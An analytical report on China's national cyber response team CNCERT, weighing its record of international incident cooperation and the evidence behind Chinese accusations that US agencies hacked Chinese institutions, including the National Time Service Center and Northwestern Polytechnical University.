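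The individual cases in the account China Daily carried are more informative. In late 2021 CNCERT noticed that hackers using the name Anonymous had defaced an international organisation's website. It told the organisation, which dealt with the problem the same day. A month earlier it had handled a similar case in another country through that country's national team. In October 2021 a fake version of a Chinese bank's website came first in Google's search results, and Google acted as soon as CNCERT contacted it. In January 2020 CNCERT traced a set of phishing emails to one domain name. It contacted the registrar and its country's national team, and the registrar suspended the domain that day.

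The most technical case began in January 2019 with a complaint from a Chinese internet company. Every 30 minutes since December, somebody had been flooding one of its domains with 50 gigabits of traffic per second. The attacker was abusing memcached, a program that websites use to keep data ready in memory. Some memcached servers answer requests from anyone, and their replies can be much larger than the requests. The attacker sent these servers requests with the victim's address forged as the return address, so the replies went to the victim. CNCERT identified such servers in 22 countries and regions and asked the national teams, Chinese operators and cloud companies to deal with them. The dates in CNCERT's account are inconsistent, since it places the worldwide outbreak of these attacks in February 2019 but its own advisory about them in March 2018.

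This is competent work, and the two defacement cases show CNCERT warning foreigners who had not asked for help. But in every case CNCERT either made the request or volunteered the warning. None describes a foreign team asking CNCERT to shut down a server in China, which is what the Malaysian bank would need. The fast responses therefore mostly show how quickly Google, a foreign registrar and other countries' teams act. CNCERT also chose the cases itself, and presumably left out the ones that went badly.

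The total would be much more useful to a prospective partner if CNCERT also published the median time between a foreign request and its first reply, the share of requests it declined, and the share that led to a takedown. It should have the data, because its procedure requires it to tell each sender the outcome. It has published none of these figures alongside the total, nor any count of requests that concerned state-linked hackers.

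### What partners say

Other teams confirm that CNCERT is a working contact. Kamata (2005), in *JPCERT/CC の国際連携について*, a presentation on the Japanese team's work abroad, listed CNCERT among coordinating bodies that were neutral towards both government and industry and had built trust by handling cases together. "Neutral" was generous even then, since CNCERT had grown out of a ministry's coordination centre. The listing still shows that a team with regular business in China was willing to describe CNCERT as a peer. Sixteen years later, after CNCERT had moved to the CAC, JPCERT/CC (2021) still named it as China's equivalent contact point, alongside the American and South Korean teams.

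Japanese officials have become less optimistic about cooperation in general. In March 2024, JPCERT/CC's head of international affairs described it as increasingly difficult in *サイバーセキュリティ国際連携の紹介* (Komiyama, 2024). The examples were FIRST's suspensions of Huawei and the Chinese camera makers Dahua and Hikvision in 2019, and of all ten Russian and Belarusian members in 2022. None of these examples concerned CNCERT's conduct.

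Kazakhstan's list of memoranda confirms that at least one foreign partner regards its agreement with CNCERT as active. The list also includes Ukraine, Japan, Israel and the Russian company Kaspersky, so STS evidently doesn't sign only with political allies, and a signature is little evidence of how much it trusts the other side. KZ-CERT publishes totals for its exchanges with foreign organisations. In 2023 it sent 1,859 alerts to 48 countries and received 771 from 31. Outsiders could check CNCERT's claims if more teams published such figures for each partner, with response times.

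The other APCERT teams let CNCERT run the platform on which they exchange data. By 2023, 31 members had registered, and they shared more than 400 reports that year. This is decent evidence that they consider CNCERT technically reliable. It is weaker evidence that they trust CNCERT with secrets, because the material is mostly routine. Zhao (2018) gives examples such as malicious web addresses and lists of machines infected with Conficker, a computer worm then ten years old. Members can also upload encryption keys, and a file encrypted for one recipient would be unreadable even to CNCERT. Twenty-three teams had uploaded keys in 2018, and the number was the same in 2023.

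CNCERT's contacts have also continued despite political disputes. In November 2025, about five weeks after China publicly accused the NSA of hacking its National Time Service Center, the programme for APCERT's conference in Australia included a talk by Ming Liu, a senior engineer at CNCERT, on using language models to make code more secure (APCERT, 2025). The head of Australia's national cyber security centre opened the day, and a researcher from one of Taiwan's teams spoke just before Liu.

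CNCERT reports that it is also active in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states; the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security bloc led by China and Russia; and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. It took part in ASEAN's annual incident exercise in 2023 with teams from all ten member states. It gives no cases or commitments for the other two groups, so they add little evidence about its conduct.

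### Requests that would embarrass Beijing

CNCERT's routine record supports a fairly favourable view of its competence. It finds problems on foreign networks, knows whom to contact and can coordinate a response across 22 countries. It also has a selfish reason to answer its partners, because a team that ignored foreign requests could not expect much help with its own. Chinese banks and internet companies are attacked from servers abroad, just as Malaysian banks are attacked from servers in China. Most of the requests are probably about ordinary crime, since about 70% of the reports that JPCERT/CC received in the last quarter of 2023 concerned phishing sites.

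Reciprocity works less well if the server belongs to a hacker who works for the Chinese state. Cutting it off could end an intelligence operation, and handing over the logs could expose one. The officials who would have to approve either step might reasonably decide that the operation mattered more than Malaysian goodwill. A non-binding memorandum would not prevent them from refusing, particularly if it let each side put its own law first.

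CNCERT's totals would not reveal such a decision. If ten of the 10,000 incidents involved Chinese state hackers and CNCERT refused to help with any of them, its success rate could still be 99.9%. Even a published count of refusals might miss the problem, because a foreign team that suspects a Chinese agency may not write to CNCERT at all, since doing so could alert the attacker.

A good routine record can still help a partner interpret an unusual case. Suppose a team has found, over several years, that CNCERT answers 95% of its requests within two days. The team then asks about a server that it thinks has a 10% chance of belonging to a Chinese agency, and gets no reply in that time. If CNCERT would stall on 60% of requests about such servers, silence is twelve times as likely for a state server as for an ordinary one (60% against 5%), and the team's suspicion should rise from 10% to about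 57%. Apart from the two-day wait, these numbers would have to come from the team's own records and judgement. An agency that understood this would reply within two days that it had looked into the matter and found nothing.

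## What has CNCERT itself accused the United States of, and on what evidence?

Between December 2024 and October 2025, CNCERT issued one notice and three reports in its own name that accuse the United States of hacking Chinese organisations. The intrusions probably happened, since CNCERT describes them in specific, mundane detail. Its evidence about who carried them out is much weaker. In the first two reports, it consists of little more than the intruders' working hours. The third, on China's National Time Service Center, makes a more serious argument, based on similarities between the intruders' software and a leaked NSA toolkit. But CNCERT does not seem to have released the software for others to compare.

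### Two unnamed victims

On 18 December 2024 CNCERT announced that it had found and handled two US cyberattacks aimed at stealing trade secrets. It blamed a suspected US intelligence agency but did not say which one, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese cyber center points finger at U.S. over alleged cyberattacks*. US officials were publicly accusing China at the time of breaking into American telecommunications carriers, so Beijing had an obvious motive to make its own accusation. On 17 January 2025 CNCERT published a report on each case without naming the victims, so outsiders cannot ask them what happened.

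One victim was a research institute that designs advanced materials. CGTN's *China releases report on U.S. cyberattacks targeting a tech enterprise* gives CNCERT's account in English. On 19 August 2024, the intruders exploited a flaw in the institute's document management system and stole an administrator's password. Two days later they planted two programs, one to receive files stolen from staff computers and one to send them abroad. Both ran only in the server's memory and left no file on its disk, which made them hard to find.

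The document system also sent software updates to staff computers. On three days in November the intruders used this function to deliver malware to 276 machines. The malware searched each disk for files containing chosen keywords, which differed each time, and deleted itself after use. CNCERT puts the loss at 4.98 gigabytes of commercial information and intellectual property.

The other victim was a large energy and digital information company. According to CNCERT's Chinese-language report, which the news site Huanqiu republished, the intruders entered through the company's Microsoft Exchange email server in 2023. One flaw let them pose as any user, and a second let them run their own commands. They then took control of more than 30 machines, including those of three network administrators and the server that held the company's code. They exported senior managers' emails, taking only certain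 dates from the largest mailboxes to keep the transfers small. On 2 May they stole network diagrams, equipment settings and a request to buy an internet gateway. CNCERT also says they stole 1.03 gigabytes from the code server.

These intruders cleared the logs after each visit and disguised one of their programs as part of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. If the account is accurate, CNCERT or somebody working with it reconstructed the intrusion well. But even an exact record of which files were stolen may not show who stole them.

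### Ten at night to eight in the morning

In both January reports, CNCERT writes that the attacks took place mostly between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Beijing time, which it converts to 10 a.m. to 8 p.m. on the US east coast. They fell mainly on American weekdays and never on a major US holiday. Nothing else in either report connects the intruders to the United States in particular.

The hours are weak evidence because they are also night-time in China, so an intruder anywhere could have chosen them to avoid an alert administrator. An American agency would probably produce this pattern, but so might a criminal in Canada or Peru, or one in Europe willing to work unusual hours.

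The holidays sound more distinctive, but an intruder could easily miss them by luck. CNCERT counts more than 30 attacks on the energy company between May and October 2023. That period contained 132 weekdays, five of them US federal holidays. Suppose an intruder who knew nothing about American holidays attacked on 30 of those weekdays at random, leaving 102 free. The chance that all five holidays would fall on free days is:

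(102/132) × (101/131) × (100/130) × (99/129) × (98/128) ≈ 27%

The likelihood ratio from the holidays is therefore at most about 3.7, and it would be lower if several attacks fell on the same day. For the materials institute, CNCERT gives only five dates. An intruder who picked five weekdays at random from that period would have missed all three federal holidays about 78% of the time, so the lack of activity on those holidays provides almost no evidence.

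The only exact time in the materials report also falls outside CNCERT's window. The intruders planted their programs at noon in Beijing on 21 August, which was midnight in Washington. This does not refute CNCERT's claim, which is only that most of the activity fell within the window.

CNCERT could make a much better argument from the same logs by checking whether the intruders' hours shifted when American clocks changed. The United States moved its clocks back an hour on 3 November 2024, between the August and November attacks on the institute, and China does not change its clocks. After that date, a team keeping American office hours would have started an hour later by Beijing time, while an intruder who worked when Chinese staff were asleep would have had no reason to change. There may have been too few sessions to show such a shift, but CNCERT could publish the time of each one so that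 others could check.

The remaining evidence concerns the intruders' skill and resources. CNCERT notes that the intruders at the energy company hardly ever reused a foreign proxy (a machine that relays traffic and hides its origin). It reasonably takes this as a sign of ample resources, but many states and some criminal groups could afford 30 proxies. The intruders at the institute used a common open-source backdoor, which CNCERT interprets as skilful disguise. The choice of tools cannot help identify the attacker if rare and common tools both count as signs of an intelligence agency.

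The report on the institute also leaves an inconsistency unexplained. In CGTN's English text, the intruders repeatedly logged in through proxies in China, but the five proxy addresses they used were "all located in Germany, Romania and other regions". Perhaps CNCERT counted only the foreign ones. The report should have explained this, because proxies in China are the only ones Chinese investigators could seize and examine.

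CNCERT said it published the energy company report to help other countries detect and prevent American attacks, but the report is surprisingly short on details that would help them do so. CNCERT hides the second half of both proxy addresses quoted in the text, leaving 65,536 possibilities for each, and replaces parts of the malware's file names with the letter X. It does append a partial list of proxies. Neither January report includes file fingerprints in its text, though these are among the most useful things one response team can send another. Programs that run only in memory may leave no file to fingerprint, but two of the programs in the energy company case were stored in an ordinary Windows folder.

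### An encryption supplier, at one remove

The next accusation, on 28 April 2025, concerned a large maker of commercial encryption products. The Cyber Security Association of China issued the report, which names CNCERT as the body that found and handled the case. The report is therefore evidence about CNCERT's investigative work, but CNCERT did not publish the accusation in its own name.

Guo Yuandan of the Global Times summarised the findings that day. In March 2024 the intruders used a previously unknown flaw in the company's customer management system to install a Trojan. In May they moved on to the system that held its product code. They took 950 megabytes from the customer system through 14 foreign addresses, and 6.2 gigabytes from the code system through three. The customer system held more than 10,000 contract orders, some from government departments, and the code system held three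 encryption projects. Somebody with that code could search it for weaknesses in products that Chinese government offices use, so this loss was potentially more serious than either of the January ones.

The Association blamed US intelligence without naming an agency. Its evidence is again the ten-hour window, the American weekdays and the absence of attacks on US holidays, described in nearly the same words as in the January reports. One American team might have worked the same hours against three targets. Alternatively, the investigators might have rounded their results to fit a pattern they expected, or reused a paragraph. A list of session times would help to settle this.

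### The National Time Service Center

On 19 October 2025 the MSS accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025). The centre, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, keeps and broadcasts Beijing Time. Phone networks, banks, power companies and the armed forces rely on it.

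CNCERT published the technical analysis the same day. The blogger Malagis found it on CNCERT's official account, and Huanqiu's copy of the Chinese text credits CNCERT as the source. The analysis is CNCERT's first accusation against a named US agency, and it divides the operation into four stages.

The first began in March 2022 with the phones of more than ten employees. The intruders used a flaw in the messaging service of a foreign brand, which CNCERT does not name, to take contacts, messages, photographs and locations. They got the password for an office computer from a network administrator's phone. They logged into that computer more than 80 times between April and August 2023, through an anonymity network, and explored the centre's systems.

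In August 2023 the attackers installed an early version of a program that CNCERT calls Back_eleven on the administrator's computer. It was so crude that they had to switch off the antivirus software remotely before each use. In March and April 2024 they deployed improved tools, and from May they used the administrator's computer to attack a firewall and the server that checks staff logins. CNCERT counts more than a thousand attacks from foreign control servers over the whole operation.

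The improved set had three main parts:

| CNCERT's name | What it did |
|---|---|
| eHome_0cx | Started with Windows, stayed hidden, contacted its controllers and loaded the other tools |
| Back_eleven | Built an encrypted tunnel for commands and stolen data |
| New_Dsz_Implant | Loaded separate modules for particular kinds of theft, 25 of them in this case |

The MSS's headline figure of 42 "special" cyberweapons is therefore somewhat inflated, because CNCERT adds together weapons, functional modules and malicious files. An engineer at another response team would probably describe three tools with many components.

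CNCERT does not say how much data was stolen, although it gives a figure to the nearest ten megabytes for each of the January thefts. It says the intruders tried to reach the centre's high-precision ground-based timing system, but does not report that they altered the time or damaged anything. The MSS went further and alleged that the NSA was preparing to disable the system, according to The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center*. This claim has the least evidence of any in the case, because reading files and preparing sabotage may require the same access. CNCERT's report describes what the tools could do in the centre's network, but contains little about how anyone intended to use them later.

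CNCERT's dates are also inconsistent. It places the last stage in May and June 2024, but then describes a theft on 13 July. It may have meant 13 June, which it also mentions, or the operation may have continued past June. Both thefts started at 9 a.m. in Beijing, or 9 p.m. in Washington, so they do not fit the office-hours argument of the earlier reports, which CNCERT does not use here.

The two agencies' roles are unclear. Huanqiu's *先后启用42款特种武器 “北京时间”遭美国网攻更多细节曝光* reports that state security officials said they had known about the intrusion from the beginning. If so, they let it continue for about two years, perhaps to watch the intruders. They also took credit for securing the evidence and guiding the centre's investigation. CNCERT does not explain whether it recovered the malware itself or analysed what the MSS gave it, so a foreign reader cannot tell how independent its analysis was.

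### The likeness to a leaked toolkit

CNCERT identifies the NSA mainly by comparing New_Dsz_Implant with DanderSpritz, a toolkit for controlling hacked Windows computers. DanderSpritz belonged to the Equation Group, a hacking group that security researchers widely identify with the NSA. An anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers published DanderSpritz and other Equation Group tools in 2017.

This kind of comparison can work well. *Details of an NSA Hacking Operation* (Schneier, 2022) recounts how Pangu Lab, a Chinese security laboratory, noticed an intrusion in 2013 and later used the leaked tools to match it to the Equation Group. The leak gave every laboratory a reference sample for such comparisons.

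According to CNCERT, New_Dsz_Implant and DanderSpritz both load separate modules for separate tasks, and their code is very similar in detail. CNCERT says New_Dsz_Implant differs in that it encrypts some of its function names, names its modules after ordinary Windows components, and imitates a user's clicks and logins to mislead antivirus software. The files' internal dates suggest that programmers built the new modules between 2016 and 2018 and the old ones in 2012 and 2013.

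CNCERT adds two weaker comparisons. First, it says that eHome_0cx made Windows load it by changing an entry in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, and that Equation Group tools change entries in the same place. But Windows determines where those entries are, so unrelated intruders who used this trick would change the same part of the registry. Second, the new tools combine standard encryption methods in several layers, whereas NOPEN, an older NSA tool, used a different combination. CNCERT calls this an upgrade, but it could equally mean that somebody else wrote the new tools.

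CNCERT attributes the phone hacking to Operation Triangulation, an iPhone hacking campaign that became public in 2023, and treats that campaign as the NSA's work without giving any evidence. Kaspersky, which discovered the campaign on its own employees' phones, did not attribute it to any government. CNCERT's case would be considerably stronger if it showed that the NSA ran the campaign.

### What a foreign engineer could check

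A foreign response team could test parts of CNCERT's evidence without its help, but most of the parts that matter are in CNCERT's hands.

| Evidence | What an outsider can check | What rests on CNCERT's word |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of proxies and control servers | Whether they appear in the outsider's own logs, and which company owns them | That the intruders used them, and when |
| Working hours and holidays | The conversion between time zones, and how easily the pattern could arise by chance | The time of each session |
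| Similarity to DanderSpritz | What the leaked toolkit contains | What the new tool contains |
| Dates inside the files | Nothing without the files | The dates, and whether anyone altered them |
| Registry entry | How Windows uses it, and whether Equation Group tools changed it | That the intruders changed it on the centre's computers |
| Amount and content of stolen data | Nothing, unless the victim speaks | All of it |

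The most useful item for other countries is CNCERT's published table of addresses for the control servers that the intruders used between August 2023 and May 2024. A team in Germany could ask a hosting company whether it still had records for one of the servers, and a university in Malaysia could search its old logs for all of them. If the university found a match, it would be a possible second victim and could check its machines for the same malware. Finding the malware would provide independent evidence that the tools exist. A failed search would mean little, because a careful intruder uses different servers for different targets.

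CNCERT's report would be far more persuasive if CNCERT released samples of New_Dsz_Implant, because any competent laboratory could then compare them with DanderSpritz. Criminals could reuse published samples, and the samples might reveal what Chinese investigators had recovered. But CNCERT had already described the tools publicly, more than a year after the last intrusion it recorded, so it had little left to hide from whoever built them. It could also have given samples privately to a few foreign laboratories with no reason to please Beijing. It may have done so, but no such laboratory has reported receiving any.

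### Could somebody else have left the same traces?

If another capable government, rather than the NSA, had broken into the time centre, CNCERT's table of addresses would look much the same. That government would still have needed servers outside China, and it could have rented them under a false name or taken over someone else's machines. In the operation that Pangu Lab described, the attackers used one of their victims in Japan to attack others, so investigators who relied on the address alone would have blamed Japan.

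The other government might also have picked the same registry entry and standard encryption, so neither helps much to distinguish the two explanations. DanderSpritz helps more. The other government could have downloaded it in 2017, but disguising the modules, adding functions and keeping everything working would have been far easier with the original source code. A government that only wanted to frame the NSA might have left the leaked tools almost unchanged, since investigators would recognise those fastest. The changes CNCERT describes are therefore some evidence that the NSA was responsible.

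The dates inside the files also point to the NSA, though only weakly. If programmers really built some modules in 2016, they had the code before the Shadow Brokers released it. But programmers can fake such dates, and the intruders in the energy company case had erased theirs. The Shadow Brokers, whom Schneier takes to be Russian, could also have had the code in 2016, since they had to obtain the tools before publishing them.

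Illustrative figures show how much the missing samples matter. A reader might start 60% confident that the NSA was responsible, since a time service with military users is an obvious target for it. Suppose malware related to DanderSpritz would turn up in 50% of such operations by the NSA and 5% of those by anyone else. If an independent laboratory confirmed the similarity, the likelihood ratio would be 10, and the reader's confidence would rise to about 94%.

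Now suppose that only CNCERT has seen the code, and that there is a 20% chance that error or political pressure would lead it to report a likeness when none existed. It would report a likeness in 60% of cases where the NSA was responsible (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) and in 24% of cases where it was not (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2). The ratio between these rates is 2.5, down from 10, so the report raises confidence that the NSA was responsible only to about 79%. Even a modest doubt about the accuracy of CNCERT's reports therefore removes most of the value of its best evidence.

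The accusation could still easily be true. Many people would have thought the NSA likely to spy on the time centre before CNCERT published anything. But a reader who believes the accusation for that reason learns little about CNCERT's honesty, because a dishonest agency could also have blamed the NSA and been right.

### Washington's replies

The US government has neither accepted nor rebutted the evidence. The NSA and US Cyber Command did not immediately comment to CyberScoop on the December 2024 notice, and the State Department had not acknowledged the allegations, according to SC Media's *China accuses US of cyberespionage against tech firms*. After the time centre accusation, an NSA official told The Record that the agency "does not confirm nor deny allegations in the media regarding its operations".

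In August 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that Washington had never responded to the accusation about the time centre, according to *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026). That is nearly right, since the NSA did reply but said nothing of substance. However, its reply is not evidence for or against the accusation, because the agency gives the same reply to true and false accusations.

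Few outside specialists seem to have examined CNCERT's technical claims in public. The security company Rescana did so briefly in *MSS Accuses NSA of Multi-Stage Cyberattack Using 42 Tools*. It reported "medium" confidence and noted that nobody had released malware samples. It also overlooked the server addresses that CNCERT had listed, so its assessment deserves limited weight.

The Record observed that neither China's allies nor private security companies had supported the accusation, whereas agencies from more than a dozen allied countries had signed an advisory that August blaming three Chinese companies for cyberespionage. The lack of support counts against the Chinese case, but allied governments have political reasons to sign together, and Western security companies may not want to expose an American operation. Some may also have stayed silent because they did not know what CNCERT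 had published. The Record first reported that China had provided no evidence, then issued a correction when it learned of the technical analysis.

CNCERT does not appear to have published another report of this kind in 2026. The newer allegations that Feng describes come from the Chinese security company 360 and an unnamed expert.

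## What have other Chinese bodies alleged, and how have outside analysts judged it?

Other Chinese bodies have made several of the best-known accusations that the United States hacks China, and some are much more credible than others. The NSA probably broke into Northwestern Polytechnical University, as CVERC and a security company alleged in 2022. US agencies may also have spied on a sports event in Harbin and on two defence companies, but the accusers published almost no evidence for either claim. The claim that US agencies invented Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, is almost certainly false. CNCERT may have worked on the defence company cases, but it has no known connection to the other three accusations.

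| Accusation | Who published it | CNCERT's part |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA hacked Northwestern Polytechnical University (September 2022) | CVERC and the security company Qihoo 360 | None known |
| US agencies invented Volt Typhoon (April, July and October 2024) | CVERC, a national virus-prevention laboratory and 360 | None known |
| The NSA attacked the Asian Winter Games (April 2025) | Harbin police | None known |
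| US intelligence hacked two defence companies (August 2025) | Cyber Security Association of China | Press accounts disagree |

### Forty-one tools at a university

On 5 September 2022, CVERC and Qihoo 360, China's largest antivirus company, blamed the university intrusion on the NSA's Office of Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the unit that breaks into foreign computers. According to Hong Kong Free Press, they said TAO had stolen more than 140 gigabytes of "high-value data" in recent years. That figure may include data from other Chinese victims.

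Lina Lau, a researcher in Australia who has investigated Chinese state hackers, pieced together the Chinese accounts in inversecos' *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China’s lense* (2025). According to these accounts, the intruders took over servers abroad, mostly in countries near China, and used 54 of them as relays. They then installed a program called SECONDDATE on the university's routers to divert web traffic. A student who tried to open a popular video site could instead reach an NSA server called FOXACID, which planted malware through a browser flaw. Another program, NOPEN, let the intruders run commands on the machines they controlled.

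Of the 41 tools the investigators counted, 16 matched tools the Shadow Brokers had leaked, and 23 were about 97% similar to leaked ones. The other two were not in the leak, but 360 said it had seen TAO use them elsewhere. As with the time centre's malware, the near matches are better evidence than the exact ones, because anyone could have copied the leaked tools.

The investigators also say they had found some of these tools at the university before the leak. That would rule out almost everyone except the NSA and whoever stole the tools from it. This is the most important claim in the case, but it has the least support because the investigators gave no dates or samples.

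The investigators also say that one intruder ran a script without changing its settings, and that the resulting error message showed the name of a folder on the intruder's own machine. They say TAO uses that name for its tools. Such a mistake is good evidence if it happened, since few people would think to fake one, but readers have only the investigators' copy of the message.

The working-hours argument is stronger here than in CNCERT's later reports. The investigators say that 98% of the attacks took place between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. US Eastern time, and none at weekends. An intruder who was only avoiding Chinese administrators would have had no reason to take weekends off, so the pattern suggests people with office jobs, though not necessarily American ones.

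The investigators hid part of every internet address they published, but they gave the complete fingerprint of a SECONDDATE file, which any response team can search for on its own network.

The accusation is probably true. The US Justice Department has described the university as heavily involved in military research, so the NSA had an obvious reason to be interested. The Record's *Beijing rebukes U.S. over alleged cyberattack on Chinese university* reports that one of the sharpest critics, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the US security company SentinelOne, complained that Chinese companies were presenting old NSA malware as news when it had hit "perfectly legitimate targets". He came close to conceding that the NSA did it.

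### Old leaks and missing data

SentinelOne's research team argued more broadly in early 2024 that, until 2023, Chinese accusations mostly recycled leaked American documents. In 2023 a Chinese industry group published a review of US hacking with nearly 150 citations, fewer than a third of them to Chinese companies. Later accusations were even less well supported. In July 2023 the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, alleged that the United States had hacked an earthquake monitoring centre in Wuhan. It cited a report by CVERC and 360 that SentinelOne could not find.

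A leaked toolkit can show that the NSA had a particular program, but investigators need evidence from the victim's machines to show that the NSA used it in Xi'an. The criticism that the evidence came from leaks therefore severely weakens the Wuhan accusation, which came with no evidence from the victim's machines, but does much less damage to the university case.

The leaks also support the Chinese accusations. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents in 2013 that described FOXACID, and the Shadow Brokers later released working NSA tools. Critics who call these leaks old news generally accept that they are genuine. The leaks show that the NSA ran operations of the kind the Chinese reports describe, so any particular accusation is fairly likely to be true, even before considering its specific evidence.

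SentinelOne overstated its case when it concluded that China had provided "no reasonable evidence" beyond recycled leaks, because the SECONDDATE fingerprint and the error message are both evidence, if incomplete. Pangu Lab's 2022 report traced one NSA-linked operation to more than 287 targets in 45 countries, as Schneier notes. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations told Motherboard that such Chinese publications were "pretty rare". Another Chinese company, Antiy, says it described some of the same group's malware at a conference in May 2016, before the Shadow Brokers' first release that August. CNCERT's list of control servers in the time centre case came out after SentinelOne wrote its critique.

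Lau read the Chinese reports partly to look for techniques she could use, and found some. She was struck by how closely the investigators had analysed the commands that intruders typed by hand, and considered changing her own methods as a result. But she warns on her blog, inversecos, that no independent source has verified the allegations. She also wanted much more detail on how the investigators had examined the routers.

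SentinelOne blames the missing data on China's state secrecy laws rather than a lack of skill. If that is right, missing data is only weak evidence that an accusation is false. For illustration, suppose a reader is 60% confident in an accusation and false accusations never come with good data. If 80% of true accusations came with good data, its absence should lower the reader's confidence to 23%. If secrecy lets only 20% of them do so, confidence should fall only to about 55%, so a Chinese report with little data should change the reader's view only slightly. But Beijing chose the secrecy rules, so they don't entitle it to be believed.

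### Three names in Harbin

On 15 April 2025, police in the north-eastern city of Harbin put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list, accusing them of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games held there that February. The police said the NSA had targeted athletes' personal data in the registration system, and that the attacks peaked from the first ice hockey game on 3 February. Chen, Master and Lee report in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents* that the police also alleged attacks on energy, transport, water, communications and defence research in the surrounding province, partly to cause "social disorder".

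The police did not explain how they had obtained the names, according to Fortune (2025). The Record's *China accuses NSA of launching cyberattacks on Asian Winter Games* notes that it is unclear whether the three people work for the US government.

CVERC had counted more than 270,000 foreign cyberattacks on the games, but that total doesn't show who was responsible. It could include automated scans, which any large public system attracts. The company 360 told the *Global Times* in August 2026 that it had helped trace the attacks to TAO and "relevant personnel", according to Feng. This identifies another participant in the investigation but adds no evidence.

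Outside specialists disagreed about how plausible the accusation was. In SC Media's *China’s allegation that NSA hacked Asian Winter Games draws suspicion*, Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd doubted that the NSA would bother to disrupt a sports event. Morgan Wright of the Center for Digital Government thought the games gave the United States and others a good opportunity to gather intelligence. John Bambenek, a security consultant, said it was impossible to know whether the accusation was accurate, mistaken or disinformation.

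Ford and Wright could both be right, because the notice makes several accusations. The NSA might well have wanted a database of foreign visitors, and could have copied it without disrupting anything. The alleged plan to cause disorder is much less likely, and proving it would require evidence of what the intruders intended. The accusations against three named individuals are harder still to prove, because investigators would have to show who carried out the intrusion, and the police published no such evidence.

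The police also accused the University of California and Virginia Tech of involvement, again without explaining how. Virginia Tech has an academic designation from the NSA, but Wright said it has no classified NSA facility from which to run such an operation. Perhaps investigators found an IP address from one of the campuses in their logs. That would prove little, because in the 2022 case CVERC and 360 listed relay machines at universities in Japan, South Korea and Mexico, and treated them as hijacked by the NSA.

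### Two defence companies and a familiar method

The Cyber Security Association of China's statement of 1 August 2025 describes two intrusions. In the first, attackers used a flaw in Microsoft Exchange to control a defence company's email from July 2022 to July 2023. *US cyberattacks target China's military industrial sectors* (Cao, 2025) reports that they took over more than 50 important machines and stole messages from 11 people, including senior managers. In the second, between July and November 2024, attackers entered the electronic file system of a military company that works on communications and satellite internet.

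The second case resembles the attack on the materials institute described in CNCERT's January 2025 report. In both, the intruders used a software update function to send malware to staff computers, searched those computers for keywords, and used proxies in Romania. The second case involved more than 300 computers. One team may have attacked two customers of the same software supplier. If so, the supplier's other customers need to know the product's name, which the press accounts of the August statement do not give.

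The similarity also makes it more likely that CNCERT worked on the August cases. Resilience Media's *China alleges the US exploited Microsoft Exchange zero-day to target defence sector* (2025) attributes them to CNCERT, while CyberScoop's *China accuses US of exploiting Microsoft zero-day in cyberattack* attributes them to the Association. The two bodies may have divided the work as they did in the encryption supplier case.

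The accounts of the statement contain almost nothing that connects the intruders to the United States. The use of Exchange flaws doesn't identify them, because many hackers exploit those flaws. In 2021 an alleged Chinese operation compromised tens of thousands of Exchange servers (Claims Journal, 2025). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the United States had used its allies to launch the attacks. The proxies in the first case were in Germany, Finland, South Korea and Singapore, but an intruder can rent a server in Germany, for example, without the German government's help.

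The statement also omitted the details that would have helped defenders most. Cimpanu (2025), in *China with the accusations again*, observes that neither the CAC nor CNCERT described the Exchange flaw, which Microsoft supposedly didn't know about when the attackers used it. The intrusion had ended two years before the statement. If Microsoft had fixed the flaw since then, there was little reason to keep it secret, and if not, Microsoft needed a warning, followed by every organisation that used Exchange. China may have told Microsoft privately, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that it did.

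Defence companies are obvious targets for American intelligence, so the accusation is quite plausible. But a reader who already found it plausible has little reason to be more confident after reading the statement.

### How much does the timing matter?

Critics also point out that Chinese accusations tend to follow American ones. The Harbin notice came a month after the US Justice Department unsealed charges against 12 people accused of hacking for China. The August 2025 statement came about a week after Microsoft blamed Chinese groups for attacks on its SharePoint software.

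Coincidences like these are weaker evidence than they look, because the United States accuses China of hacking so often. If major US accusations came at random, once a month on average, a Chinese statement published on an arbitrary date would have about a 63% chance of following one within a month and a 21% chance of following one within a week.

The longer pattern is more convincing evidence that diplomacy influences what China publishes. SentinelOne traces China's media campaign to July 2021, when the United States, Britain and the European Union jointly condemned Chinese hacking. The *Global Times* mentioned the NSA only twice in 2021, neither time about a specific hacking operation, but 24 times in 2022 in connection with hacking tools or operations. *China's attribution strategy has changed; it's time for us to catch up* (Weber, 2025) adds that Beijing usually ignores or denies an accusation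 that Japan, Germany or Taiwan makes alone, but makes its own accusations when they join the United States in accusing it.

Diplomatic timing doesn't make an accusation false, though. A government with genuine cases on file would also choose a useful moment to publish them, and SentinelOne thinks Chinese companies had probably been writing such reports and holding them back since at least 2016. The delay matters more to other potential victims, who could have used a warning about the Exchange flaw in 2023, when giving one presumably had less diplomatic benefit.

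### Volt Typhoon and the five addresses

Unlike the accusations about the university, the games and the defence companies, which concern attacks on China, CVERC's Volt Typhoon reports try to clear China of attacks on the United States. Microsoft and security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand identified Volt Typhoon as a Chinese state operation in May 2023. US agencies later warned that it was positioning itself to disrupt essential services in a crisis or war. The allied account appears in advisories such as the Australian Signals Directorate's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*.

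CVERC's *Volt Typhoon* (April 2024) started with 29 malware samples that Microsoft and the allied agencies had listed. It found 13 of them on VirusTotal, a Google service that analyses suspicious files. VirusTotal linked those 13 to five internet addresses. The paper then looked for other attacks linked to all five and found Dark Power, a criminal gang that encrypts victims' files and demands a ransom. The security company ThreatMon had published a report on the gang in April 2023, and the report's list of addresses was hidden under a picture on the back cover. The paper concluded that Volt Typhoon was probably a criminal group, and that American officials had blamed China to get bigger budgets.

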